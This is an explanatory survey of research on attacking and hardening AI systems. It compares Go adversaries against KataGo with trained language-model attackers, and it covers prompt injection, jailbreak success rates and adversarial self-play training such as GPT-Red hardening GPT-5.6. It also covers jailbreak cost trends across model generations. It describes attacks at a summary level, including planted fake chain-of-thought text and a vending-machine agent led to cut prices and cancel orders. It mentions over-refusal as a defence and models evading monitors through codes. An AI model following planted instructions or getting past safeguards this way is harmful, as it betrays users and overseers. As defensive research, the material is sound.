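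Two separate tests would be more useful. One can check that an attacker does not succeed through general ability by comparing it with a similarly capable model that has not trained to attack. Yin and colleagues did this with the untrained copy of their attacker, which almost never succeeded. It would be worth confirming that the two copies still have similar benchmark scores, but attack training is unlikely to have made a small model generally more capable than Terra.

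The other test is whether the attacker has learned something about one particular target. Suppose that success depended only on a single attacking strength, a, and a single level of resistance, r:

logit(ASR) = a − r

If two attackers differed only in general strength, the one that did better against one target would do better against every target. If the first does better against target X and the second does better against target Y, at least one of them must have learned something specific to its target. This reversal is the closest equivalent to a cycle when attackers and targets have different roles.

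The Go attackers are specialists by this test. Wang and colleagues trained one passing attacker against KataGo's newest network and another against an older, weaker one. Each did better against the network it had trained against, so the attacker trained against the newest network did worse against the weaker one.

Prompted language models show little sign of a crossover. Kurakin and colleagues tested four Gemini models as attackers against seven targets, and the most capable attacker did best against every target. Panfilov and colleagues found the same tendency in a much larger set, where attackers' average success rose almost linearly with their MMLU-Pro scores. These attackers seem to differ mainly in a single general attacking skill.

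The four-billion-parameter attacker is harder to classify, but on present evidence it specializes in attacking generally, rather than in attacking one opponent as the Go program does with KataGo. Training it against Terra also made it slightly better against GPT-5.6-Luna, an easier target it had trained on earlier, which suggests a general skill at prompt injection. Further training against Muse-Spark-1.2 raised its single-attempt success against that model from 14.2% to 61.9%, but Yin and colleagues do not report how the retrained attacker does against Terra. If it does worse than before, some of the gain is specific to Muse.

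### What the two cases have in common

Both kinds of attacker had to train on easier targets first. Wang and colleagues moved their Go attacker to a harder target once it was winning at least half its games, whereas Yin and colleagues moved their language-model attacker on after only a few successes against the next target. Needing easier targets first is a general feature of learning from rewards, so it is weak evidence that Go engines and language models have similar flaws.

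A more informative similarity is that attacks partly transfer to other systems, which suggests that separately trained systems share weaknesses. The cyclic attacker won a few percent of games against two other superhuman engines, and the four-billion-parameter attacker broke models from several companies. But attacks seem to transfer to weaker systems differently in the two cases. The cyclic attacker became worse against the earliest KataGo network as it learned to beat strong ones, and the passing attacker did much the same. For language models, *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks, reports that prompts from PAIR and some other methods worked better on new targets than on the models used to write them. It suggests that this happens when the original model is more capable or has stronger safety training than the new target.

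Language models' resistance to jailbreaks may therefore be closer to a single scale, where an attack that works on one model also works on less resistant ones. Go networks seem to have weaknesses that are more specific to each network. What works against one engine is a poor guide to what will work against an earlier version, even one that is clearly worse at Go.

People can also understand many of the failures in both cases. Pelrine understood the ring attack well enough to carry it out alone, which is strong evidence that it exploits a general weakness rather than a rare arrangement of stones. Yin and colleagues described how their attacker's style changed during training but did not test whether a person could use that style successfully. With language models, automated attacks also draw on people's discoveries. Panfilov and colleagues note that automated methods do not naturally find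 some of the strategies people have invented, and that these strategies transfer well between models. People often miss strange-looking inputs that automated searches find using a model's weights.

### How much the differences matter

The rules of Go determine who won, while a language-model experiment needs some other way to recognize success. This difference matters least for prompt injection, where a program can often check whether the target took a particular action. It matters more for jailbreaks, where the result depends on a fallible judge. A 97% win rate in Go therefore isn't directly comparable to a 97% success rate in jailbreaking, but the difference affects how precisely researchers can measure the problem more than whether the problem exists.

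A second difference is that KataGo was trained to win against an opponent that punished its mistakes, whereas language models are trained mostly to be useful to people who are not trying to trick them. Tseng and colleagues consider Go an especially favourable setting for robustness for this reason, and also because KataGo is far better than any human and an attacker can make only legal moves, while a language model can be given any text. If a system can be exploited even under these conditions, we should expect the same of systems trained under worse ones.

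This argument strengthens the inference from Go to language models, but it has limits. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable for a reason specific to them. Some language models also now train against active opponents. OpenAI hardened Terra by training it against its attacking model, GPT-Red, but the small attacker still often broke it, so these attacks can work even on a target that has already faced an attacker.

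The inference from language models to Go is weaker than the reverse, because language models are easier to attack in some ways. A Go attacker has to hold enough of the board while it prepares its trap, and it loses the game if the trap fails. A failed prompt usually wastes only one query. If researchers had not attacked KataGo directly, we could have concluded little about Go from the success of small attackers against language models.

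Go engines and language models also differ in the defenses available to them. Tseng and colleagues point out that playing Go well and being hard to exploit do not fundamentally conflict, since a perfect player would do both. A language model can become harder to jailbreak by refusing more requests, including harmless ones, and Panfilov and colleagues suspect that this partly explains why the Llama 2 models resisted so well. KataGo cannot refuse, because it must always make a move or pass. Its continuing weakness therefore does not show that a language model must remain easy to jailbreak, though a model that refuses too much would be of little use.

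The most serious difference is that KataGo fails at the game it trained to win when it loses a ring of stones, whereas a language model that gives harmful help may do the task very well, and its failure is agreeing to do it. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured how well jailbroken Claude models perform by giving them science questions under 28 different jailbreaks. Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal performance, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it could reason at length.

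A jailbreak is therefore usually better evidence of a gap in a model's safety training than of a gap in its abilities. KataGo's failure is arguably also a gap in training, since rings are rare in self-play and a person can learn to handle them from a few examples. This similarity supports the broad conclusion that training can leave serious failures in situations it rarely covers. But a jailbreak doesn't show that a model has hidden weaknesses in something it does very well, such as mathematics.

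Prompt injection falls between the Go result and jailbreaks. A model that follows a planted instruction may have misjudged what its user wants, and making that judgment correctly is part of its task. The four-billion-parameter attacker's later injections, which no longer contradicted the user, seem to exploit this kind of misjudgment. Their success is closer to the Go result than a jailbreak is.

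An even closer counterpart to the Go attacks would be a small attacker that made a much more capable model give wrong answers to questions it normally gets right, with a program checking the answers. The trained attackers that beat leading language models made them follow the wrong instructions or give help they should have refused. For now, the best evidence that a weak attacker can find errors in a superhuman skill comes from Go.

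## What happens when a language model is trained against its attackers?

A language model trained against an attacker becomes much harder for that attacker to break. How well it resists other attackers depends on how varied the training attacks were and whether they can practise against the finished model. In the largest published experiment of this kind, OpenAI used its attacking model, GPT-Red, to harden GPT-5.6.

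### Why fixed tests mislead

Developers often test a defence with a fixed list of known attacks. A low attack success rate shows that the defence stops those attacks, but a real attacker who fails will try something else.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defences against attackers that adapt. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack method they thought most likely to work, such as reinforcement learning or a search in which a language model keeps rewriting the most promising attacks. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

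Two of the defences add instructions or markers to the prompt to keep the model on its user's task. A benchmark's standard attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against the hardened model Meta-SecAlign, the standard attacks succeeded 2% of the time and the adaptive search 96%. The search also got past each of three filters more than 90% of the time and past a fourth 71% of the time.

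Another defence, MELON, runs the model twice, the second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request. If the model makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from a planted instruction, and MELON raises an alarm. The search beat MELON in 76% of cases when the attacker had no description of how it worked, and in 95% when the attacker had one.

Automated attacks can also miss failures. On a selected set of scenarios, the search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. This compares hundreds of people with one program, so it doesn't show that a typical person attacks better than the search.

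Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether an attacker could break each defence, not how much computing power it would take. A defence that fails this test may still stop careless or poorly equipped attackers, as Nasr and colleagues say of filters.

Three of the twelve defences trained the model on examples of attacks, a method called adversarial training. Nasr and colleagues compare the failure of these three to earlier experience with image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks gave little protection against new ones. Training worked better when the procedure kept searching for new attacks on the current version of the classifier, but only against the kinds of attack it searched for.

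### Training both sides at once

The equivalent for language models is training an attacker and a defender together. The attacker gets a reward when the defender gives a harmful answer, and the defender gets one when it does not. If these were the only rewards, the defender could win by refusing every request.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, prevent this by including harmless requests. A single model plays both attacker and defender. As the attacker, it receives a plain request, harmful half the time, and rewrites it to make a harmful request harder to recognize or a harmless one look suspicious. The model then answers the rewritten request as the defender. In each role, it can reason without the other role seeing that reasoning.

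A judge model decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal. Training rewards the defender for a harmless answer and penalizes it for a harmful one. It also rewards the defender for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and penalizes it for the reverse. The attacker therefore benefits from provoking either a harmful answer or an unnecessary refusal.

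Liu and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified version of this game, no prompt produces an answer that the judge scores as harmful at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In this version, the judge scores harmful answers below zero, plain refusals at zero, and safe, useful answers above zero. The defender tries to raise the average score and the attacker tries to lower it. The defender could always refuse and average zero, so its equilibrium average must be at least zero. If any prompt scored below zero, the attacker could do better by switching to it, so the game would not be at equilibrium.

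This is the counterpart of an unexploitable strategy in Go, and it is about as hard to reach. The proof doesn't show that training will reach an equilibrium, and the rewards used in practice differ somewhat from those in the proof. The judge also decides what counts as safe, so a harmful answer that it misses would satisfy the guarantee.

Some researchers therefore train the judge too. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) alternates between training an attacker, a defender and a judge. After training, the judge with 14 billion parameters classified 98.2% of test answers correctly. The one with four billion was right only 56.2% of the time on a three-way choice between unsafe answers, refusals and helpful safe answers, and a judge that inaccurate will often reward the wrong side.

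### Why the attacker's success rises and falls

Suppose an attacker has two kinds of attack, one that works 60% of the time and another that works 40% of the time. The attacker learns to use the first kind, so the defender sees mostly those attacks and learns to resist them, until they work only 10% of the time. The second kind now works better. As the attacker switches to it, its success rate climbs back towards 40%, until the defender learns to resist that kind as well.

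When Wallace and colleagues trained attackers and defenders together, each dip in the attacker's success came when the defender had learned to resist its current approach. Crude attempts to override the defender's instructions appeared early in training, and more elaborate attacks appeared only later.

An attacker's success rate can fall because the defender has improved or because the attacker has stopped finding new attacks. Wallace and colleagues checked which had happened by playing saved versions of the attacker and defender against each other. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every version of the defender, so the attacker had kept improving without losing its ability to break earlier defenders. Attackers trained against a fixed defender became good mainly at beating that defender.

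The attacker and defender also need to be reasonably well matched at the start. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that if both begin untrained, the defender soon dominates, because resisting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. They therefore trained the attacker alone first.

Training an attacker against several defenders makes it less likely to settle on one trick. In early runs by Wallace and colleagues with a single defender, the attacker often learned only a narrow range of attacks. When the defenders have different weaknesses, the attacker does better by testing each one to see what works. In one experiment with nine defenders, many of the attacks the attacker found for one defender failed against the others.

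An attacker can have a high success rate even if it uses only a narrow range of attacks. Tan and colleagues trained one such attacker against fixed targets, with no penalty for repeating itself. It broke a weakly defended Llama model 98.2% of the time but a better-defended one less than 3% of the time. Their full method succeeded 85.4% of the time against the first model and 6.6% against the second. A defender trained against the narrow attacker would have learned to resist little more than one style of attack.

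### Results with small models

Liu and colleagues compared joint training with training on fixed attacks for a defender with 14 billion parameters. On a benchmark of disguised harmful requests, the original model gave harmful answers 74.2% of the time. Training on fixed attacks reduced this to 50.5%, and joint training to 37.2%.

Joint training worked better against some attacks that adapt to the target than against others. PAIR's success rate fell from 21.8% against the original model to 10.8% against the jointly trained one. The success rate of a more elaborate method, which plans an attack over several turns of conversation, fell only from 76% to 66%, possibly because the training had used single-turn attacks.

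Bullwinkel and colleagues trained separate attackers and defenders with GRPO, a common method that compares attacks within a group. After training on its own against GPT-4.1, a 14-billion-parameter attacker broke that model on 91% of harmful requests in conversations of up to five turns, up from 60% before training. It also broke three smaller models it had not trained against, on 82% to 93% of requests. Models made poor attackers when the researchers only removed their safety training, so willingness to attack is evidently not enough.

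They then trained attackers of two sizes together with a seven-billion-parameter defender. The table shows how often the defender gave harmful answers on four benchmarks, and how often it answered harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Harmless requests answered (WildJailbreak) | Harmless requests answered (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
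| Before training | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| Trained with 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| Trained with 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% | 88.8% | 93.6% |

The larger attacker produced a safer defender, but that defender refused about one in nine of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. Progress was slowest on DAN, a collection of human-written jailbreaks. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect the cause is their attacker, which had narrowed to a few ways of framing its requests. Two published remedies for this narrowing did not solve the problem.

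Both studies tested their finished defenders with existing benchmarks and methods. Neither reports the harder test used in Go, which is to freeze the defender and train a new attacker against it.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red is much larger than these attackers and is not weak in any sense used so far. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and used about as much compute as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent production models. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an earlier automated attacker that OpenAI used to look for weaknesses in its browser agent.

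In a typical training round, the defender works on an ordinary task, such as researching a question on the web. Just before the defender reads outside material, GPT-Red can edit one piece of it, such as a search result, an email or a few unimportant files. GPT-Red also receives a goal, such as getting the defender to send out private data. It can test drafts on the defender and revise them based on the results before submitting a final version.

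GPT-Red gets no reward for an attack that breaks the rules, for instance by changing something a real outsider could not control. The defender must also finish its original task, so it gains little by ignoring all outside material.

Being able to revise drafts helps an attacker a great deal. In a separate test with an ordinary prompted attacker, Wallace and colleagues found that queries that each built on the last broke more cases than the same number of independent tries. GPT-Red was trained to use its queries this way.

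### GPT-Red against people

Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with human attackers in attacks on GPT-5.1. They used scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition, which GPT-Red had not seen in training. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, while human attackers found one in 13%.

GPT-5.5, the model GPT-Red started from, roughly matched human attackers when it wrote a single attack without testing it first. It did much better when it could test drafts on the target, and GPT-Red did better still. Part of GPT-Red's lead over people therefore comes from testing attacks on the target, and part comes from its training.

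This seems to reverse the result of Nasr and colleagues, whose human attackers outdid the automated search, but both the attackers and the tests were very different. In the competition scenarios, somebody else had already chosen the setting and the goal. Wallace and colleagues say people may still come up with kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not produce.

GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

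### How much harder GPT-5.6 became to break

After GPT-Red finished training, OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on the less successful half of a set of attacks and kept the more successful half for testing. They also held out one dataset from each area, such as web search, and everything involving coding agents.

On these held-out sets, GPT-5.6, which OpenAI calls its most robust model, resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. The researchers had picked attacks that had worked before, which lowered the scores, and grading errors kept some scores below 100%.

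In a repeat of the competition scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded in under 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6, even though it could test its drafts on the model. None of the competition's human-written attacks worked. Resistance rose most against "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, in which the planted text imitates the target's reasoning, from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6.

The last comparison spans several generations of models, so GPT-Red is probably not responsible for the whole gain. Earlier versions of GPT-Red supplied attacks for training the models in between, but those models also improved in other ways.

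The order of training also favours the defender in these results. GPT-5.6 trained on GPT-Red's attacks, but GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. It could adapt an individual attack to GPT-5.6, but without updating its weights. As with KataGo, the side that trains last tends to win, so a low success rate for GPT-Red is unsurprising at this stage.

### The small attacker's later success

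Later in 2026, Yin and colleagues attacked models that had already been trained. Their four-billion-parameter attacker often broke GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra, but rarely GPT-5.6-Sol, which it had not trained on. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes Sol as the flagship, Terra as a lower-cost model, and Luna as the fastest and cheapest of the three.

Most of the conflict between this result and OpenAI's success rate of under 4% is only apparent. OpenAI's figure is an average over single attempts, so it should be compared with the small attacker's single-attempt rates: 69.6% against Luna, 18.3% against Terra and 2.9% against Sol. Wallace and colleagues refer only to "GPT-5.6" in their paper, but their announcement names Sol as the hardened model, so the paper's figures are probably for Sol. If so, the two attackers had similarly little success against it.

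A low success rate per attempt can still be a problem if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 4% chance of success, an attacker who tries ten times could succeed at least once in up to about 34% of cases (1 − 0.96¹⁰).

An "attempt" also means different things in the two experiments. GPT-Red could test drafts on the target in the same scenario before each final attack. The small attacker wrote its prompts without seeing any of the target's answers, but it had already trained at length against Luna and Terra. The benchmarks, the planted goals and the models' reasoning settings differed too.

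The small attacker's success against Terra and Luna shows that a much weaker model can break members of a hardened family if it trains after they do. It does not show that the small model is a better attacker than GPT-Red, because nobody has published results for GPT-Red against Terra on the same benchmark. It is also unclear how closely Terra and Luna's training matched Sol's. If they saw fewer of GPT-Red's attacks, their weakness is weaker evidence of how well the method works.

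The experiment also doesn't show that the hardening was useless, because the small attacker had no success until it had first trained against an easier model. Training against GPT-Red's attacks may account for some of that difficulty, but we can't tell from the experiment how much.

OpenAI's results don't show that Sol would resist an attacker trained against it. To compare the two attackers directly, researchers would have to test both on the same cases with the same number of queries.

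### What the defender loses

The most obvious drawback is that the model may refuse harmless requests. In a comparison by Liu and colleagues, a defence called LLM-LAT stopped nearly all harmful answers from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, but it also cut the share of harmless requests the model answered from 92.4% to 0.4%. Their own method raised that share slightly above 92.4%.

A model trained against an attacker can become less helpful in general, even if it is rewarded for answering harmless requests. Liu and colleagues tested the general helpfulness of their 14-billion-parameter model by measuring how often a judge preferred its answers to those of a stronger model. Training only on the attack game lowered that rate from 36.9% to 21.0%. Mixing ordinary conversations into the training raised it to 38.1%, but the model then gave harmful answers to 37.2% of disguised requests, compared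 with 27.2% when trained only on the game. Even 37.2% was half the original model's rate.

Training against attackers seems to do less harm to skills that are easy to test. The defenders trained by Bullwinkel and colleagues kept almost the same scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning, and those trained by Tan and colleagues did about as well as before on mathematics, science and programming. OpenAI says GPT-5.6's normal capabilities did not suffer and that the model does not resist attacks by refusing legitimate requests, but the announcement by Wallace and colleagues gives no figures for either claim.

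Joint training needs modest extra computing for small models. It took Liu and colleagues 44% to 48% longer than training on fixed attacks, before they added the ordinary conversations. Few organisations could afford to train GPT-Red, though OpenAI can reuse its attacks for later models.

Covering a wide range of attacks is harder. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on image-based attacks, multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks, so GPT-5.6's resistance to typed prompt injections is a poor guide to how it handles those. For smaller models, Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding the attacker for using new strategies and adding jailbreaks from other sources to the defender's training. Adding outside jailbreaks would help even if the attacker kept to a few strategies, but the defender would again depend partly on known attacks, which joint training was meant to avoid.

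## Is each new generation of models harder to break?

Some companies' models have become much harder to break from one generation to the next, particularly for people seeking help with biological weapons, but other companies' models have not. In July 2026, a random search costing less than $300 could still find a reliable jailbreak for two of four leading models. The difference seems to depend more on how much a company invests in safeguards than on how capable its model is.

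### What to measure

Attack success rates are a poor guide to change over time, because a new model usually does well against attacks collected from older ones. A better measure is how much money, computing or expert time an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. Suppose an attacker tries candidate attacks at random. If a share q of the candidates work and each costs c to test, the expected cost of finding one that works is

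cost = c / q

A defender who halves q therefore doubles the attacker's cost. To judge whether this was worthwhile, one would compare that increase with the staff and computing the defense required and the harmless requests the model now refuses.

Finding an attack can take far more effort than reusing it. Anyone can copy a published jailbreak with almost no effort until the company blocks it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually block a jailbreak once they know about it. In the Go experiments, researchers measured the computing used by both sides and found that discovering attacks took about 18 times as much as fixing them. For commercial language models, the published figures cover only some of the resources each side uses.

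### How long experts take

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) records how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many harmful requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. The first took an expert 10 minutes to break and the second more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long. Both tests covered biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas.

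The table adds two comparisons from the talk by Davies, who works on the institute's attacks.

| What differs | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Type of request, same model | About 10 minutes for other harmful requests | About 5 hours for biological misuse |
| Company, recent models | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The 40-fold increase probably overstates how much harder it became to discover an attack. The experts broke the first model with a publicly known method that someone else had already discovered, but they had to develop a new one for the second. The increase still helps the defender, because a person with no special skill could have copied the attack on the first model.

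Expert time is also an inconsistent measure, and Davies calls it "pretty rough". The experts learn from each model they attack, so 7 hours of their work in 2025 may reflect more skill than 7 hours a year earlier. This would make the defenders' progress look smaller than it was. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the institute chose them to illustrate how far the best safeguards had come.

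The institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Models with downloadable weights were much easier to break, because an attacker can cheaply train away their refusals and switch off any separate filter.

Results from 2026 suggest that experts still need hours rather than weeks to break new models. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and that it worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version. According to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card, the institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every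 round of testing up to the launch, some within hours. The testers had extensive gray-box access, which ordinary users lack.

These figures concern cybersecurity instead of biology, so they do not continue the earlier series. They may even reflect progress, since in 2025 jailbreaking a model for requests outside biology could take only minutes.

### A search that needs almost no skill

FAR.AI replaced the expert with a program that combines known tricks at random. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. Some carry the harmful request, and others disguise it, add false context or follow up on the model's first answer. Together they can form more than 100 million different attacks.

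The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. They tested the attacks on 360 harmful requests in five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. To save money, they first tried each attack on a few requests and continued only with those that did well. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area.

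The table gives the results from July 2026, with the estimated cost of finding one universal jailbreak by random search.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert attacks | Cost by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

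About one random attack in 16 worked against Grok 4.5, so a cost of $58 works out to a little under $4 per candidate. This figure is approximate because the researchers also corrected for attacks that largely duplicate one another. For the two strongest models, $14,000 is a lower bound, because when none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true success rate could be anywhere from zero to about 0.3%. If it is zero, this kind of search would never succeed.

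The random search is the weakest attacker in this line of research. It has no model of its target and does not adjust after failed attempts, yet it found reliable ways to get help with weapons or cyberattacks from two companies' flagship models.

Expertise made the search far more efficient. The expert red-teamer's attacks were universal 77% of the time against Grok 4.5 and 46% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% for the random attacks. Against the two strongest models, expertise made no difference to the number of universal attacks. The expert's attacks did best in the same areas as the random ones, so Timm and colleagues think the expert exploited the same weaknesses more effectively rather than finding new ones.

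FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, describes $58 as enough to extract harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every area tested. But the technical report counts an attack that is universal in only one area, and none of the expert's attacks on that model was universal for biology. FAR.AI's cost figures also assume that the attacker already has its toolkit.

The automated graders probably missed some successful attacks. Three of them had to agree before an answer counted as a success. In a check against human labels, they wrongly accepted 2.3% of failed attacks but missed 23.6% of successful ones, and 33% of those in biology. If that 33% rate applied to every attack, one that always worked in biology would score only 67%, too low to count as universal. Some biological attacks did pass the threshold on an older Grok model, so the rate cannot be the same for every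 attack, but a count of zero in biology is still less reassuring than it looks.

### Newer models in the same family

Timm and colleagues also tested the previous model from each of three companies. Grok 4.5 no longer had Grok 4.3's weakness in biology, where 10 of the expert's attacks had been universal. But in the other four areas it had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more, and the random search found more of them overall in Grok 4.5.

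Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had no universal jailbreaks either, so the test is too easy to show whether their successors improved on them. The security company 0DIN keeps a catalogue of jailbreaks that does show differences between models. Its *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11* reports that 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is probably too low, because 0DIN lost access to Fable 5 before it finished testing.

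A catalogue of old attacks also favours the newest model, whose developer has had the most time to block them. 0DIN found jailbreaks in Fable 5 while FAR.AI found none, presumably because a method can work on some requests without being universal. Companies and attackers also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. Soon after Fable 5 launched, Anthropic said that one claimed jailbreak of the model was not a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

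The UK institute broke GPT-5.6 repeatedly, while FAR.AI, which used only fixed attacks, did not break it at all. FAR.AI left out methods that revise an attack in response to the target's answers because they cost much more to run, though Timm and colleagues say these methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. The institute's testers could adapt their attacks, had extra access and worked on versions that OpenAI was still repairing. GPT-5.6 therefore seems to resist a cheap search for known weaknesses but not a few hours of skilled work under favourable conditions.

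### Public contests

Prompt injection contests are another way to measure an attacker's effort. In Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, 464 people made more than 240,000 attempts on 13 models in three weeks, and more than 8,000 of those attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against the most resistant model, or about 200 attempts per success, to 8.5% against the least resistant, or about 12 attempts per success.

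About 3% of all attempts succeeded, a rate similar to that of the 2025 contest, which had 1.8 million attempts. The similar rates don't rule out improvement, because the contests used different models and some scenarios in the newer one also required the attacker to keep the target from revealing what it had done. But thousands of attempts succeeded, so people were still finding ways to break these models.

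### The newest models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and describes it as much more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect prompt injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79% per query in tests based on the attacking model GPT-Red, which made successful attacks about 18 times rarer.

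Gray Swan's outside test shows a smaller improvement. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 contests and estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would work, which was 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 2.1% for Sol and 0.6% for Astra. An attacker would then need about 3.5 times as many attempts against Astra (about 53 instead of 15) to have the same 27% chance of success as against Sol.

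The gap between 18 and 3.5 may partly reflect what Astra trained on. OpenAI used GPT-Red's approach both to train Astra and to test it, whereas people wrote the contest attacks. But the contest attacks are also biased, because contestants developed them against earlier models. Neither figure measures attacks by someone who trains against Astra itself, as Yin and colleagues did with the smaller GPT-5.6 models.

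OpenAI also ran harder tests. In one, attackers not used in Astra's training adjusted their approach over several turns of conversation, and Astra did better than earlier models. Four outside companies attacked Astra with gray-box access and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required both forbidden help and evidence that the model remained capable while giving it. OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and the company added protections against them.

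This search gives a partial measure of the resources a defender needs. One measured portion used about 200,000 GPU-hours, roughly one Nvidia A100 chip running for 23 years, counting only the target's side of the conversations. That is far more than the random search needed for Grok, though the comparison isn't entirely fair, since a defence protects against many attackers at once.

Astra is also less helpful than Sol on harmless biology requests. In tests by the biosecurity organization SecureBio, it answered 95.3% of them, compared with 99% for Sol, while refusing 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2%. OpenAI reports that on broader tests Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessors and handles harmful ones more safely, so the loss seems to be specific to biology.

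Anthropic's recent models show less steady progress. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark, but its overall resistance to attacks on agents was broadly similar to that of earlier models. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, according to Anthropic. These requests didn't use a jailbreak, so the result concerns the model's basic refusals.

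### Capability or investment?

One explanation for the improvements is that smarter models are better at recognizing attacks. Panfilov and colleagues rely on this idea when they forecast that human red-teaming will stop being effective once models surpass human ability. If they are right, attackers of fixed skill will gradually succeed less often against every company's models, and equally capable models should be about equally hard to break.

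Some evidence suggests that capability helps models resist attacks. Timm and colleagues say that models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer, because they have more chance to notice a suspicious request and a monitor has more reasoning to inspect. But extra reasoning protected GPT-5.6-Terra only slightly from Yin and colleagues' attacker.

The other explanation, which Davies argues for, is that resistance depends on how much a company invests in safeguards. If so, equally capable models should differ widely in how hard they are to break, and the same model should resist some kinds of request much better than others. A company that spends little on safeguards could release a more capable model that is no safer than its last one.

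The best evidence for this view is the model that took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Its general ability was the same in both cases, so ability cannot explain the 30-fold difference. Davies attributes the difference to the company's targeted work on biological misuse. As UK AISI notes, some of it may also arise because biological weapons requests have fewer innocent uses, which makes them easier to block without harming ordinary users. The investment explanation is also a better fit for the hundredfold differences in FAR.AI's costs, the mixed record of Grok 4.5, and the weak correlation between capability and resistance in the 2025 contest.

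Greater capability can even create a weakness. UK AISI gives the example of an attacker and a model communicating in a language or code that a separate, less capable monitoring model doesn't understand.

The two explanations could both be true. Investment may achieve more when the underlying model is capable, because the model can apply its safety training more intelligently and the company can use it to build better attackers for training. GPT-Red, for instance, started from GPT-5.5. A cleaner test would have the same people attack two models that differ in ability but received the same safety training.

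Attackers also improve, so any forecast based on today's methods is doubtful. Davies says that each time defenders made progress, the institute's team developed more sophisticated attacks. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

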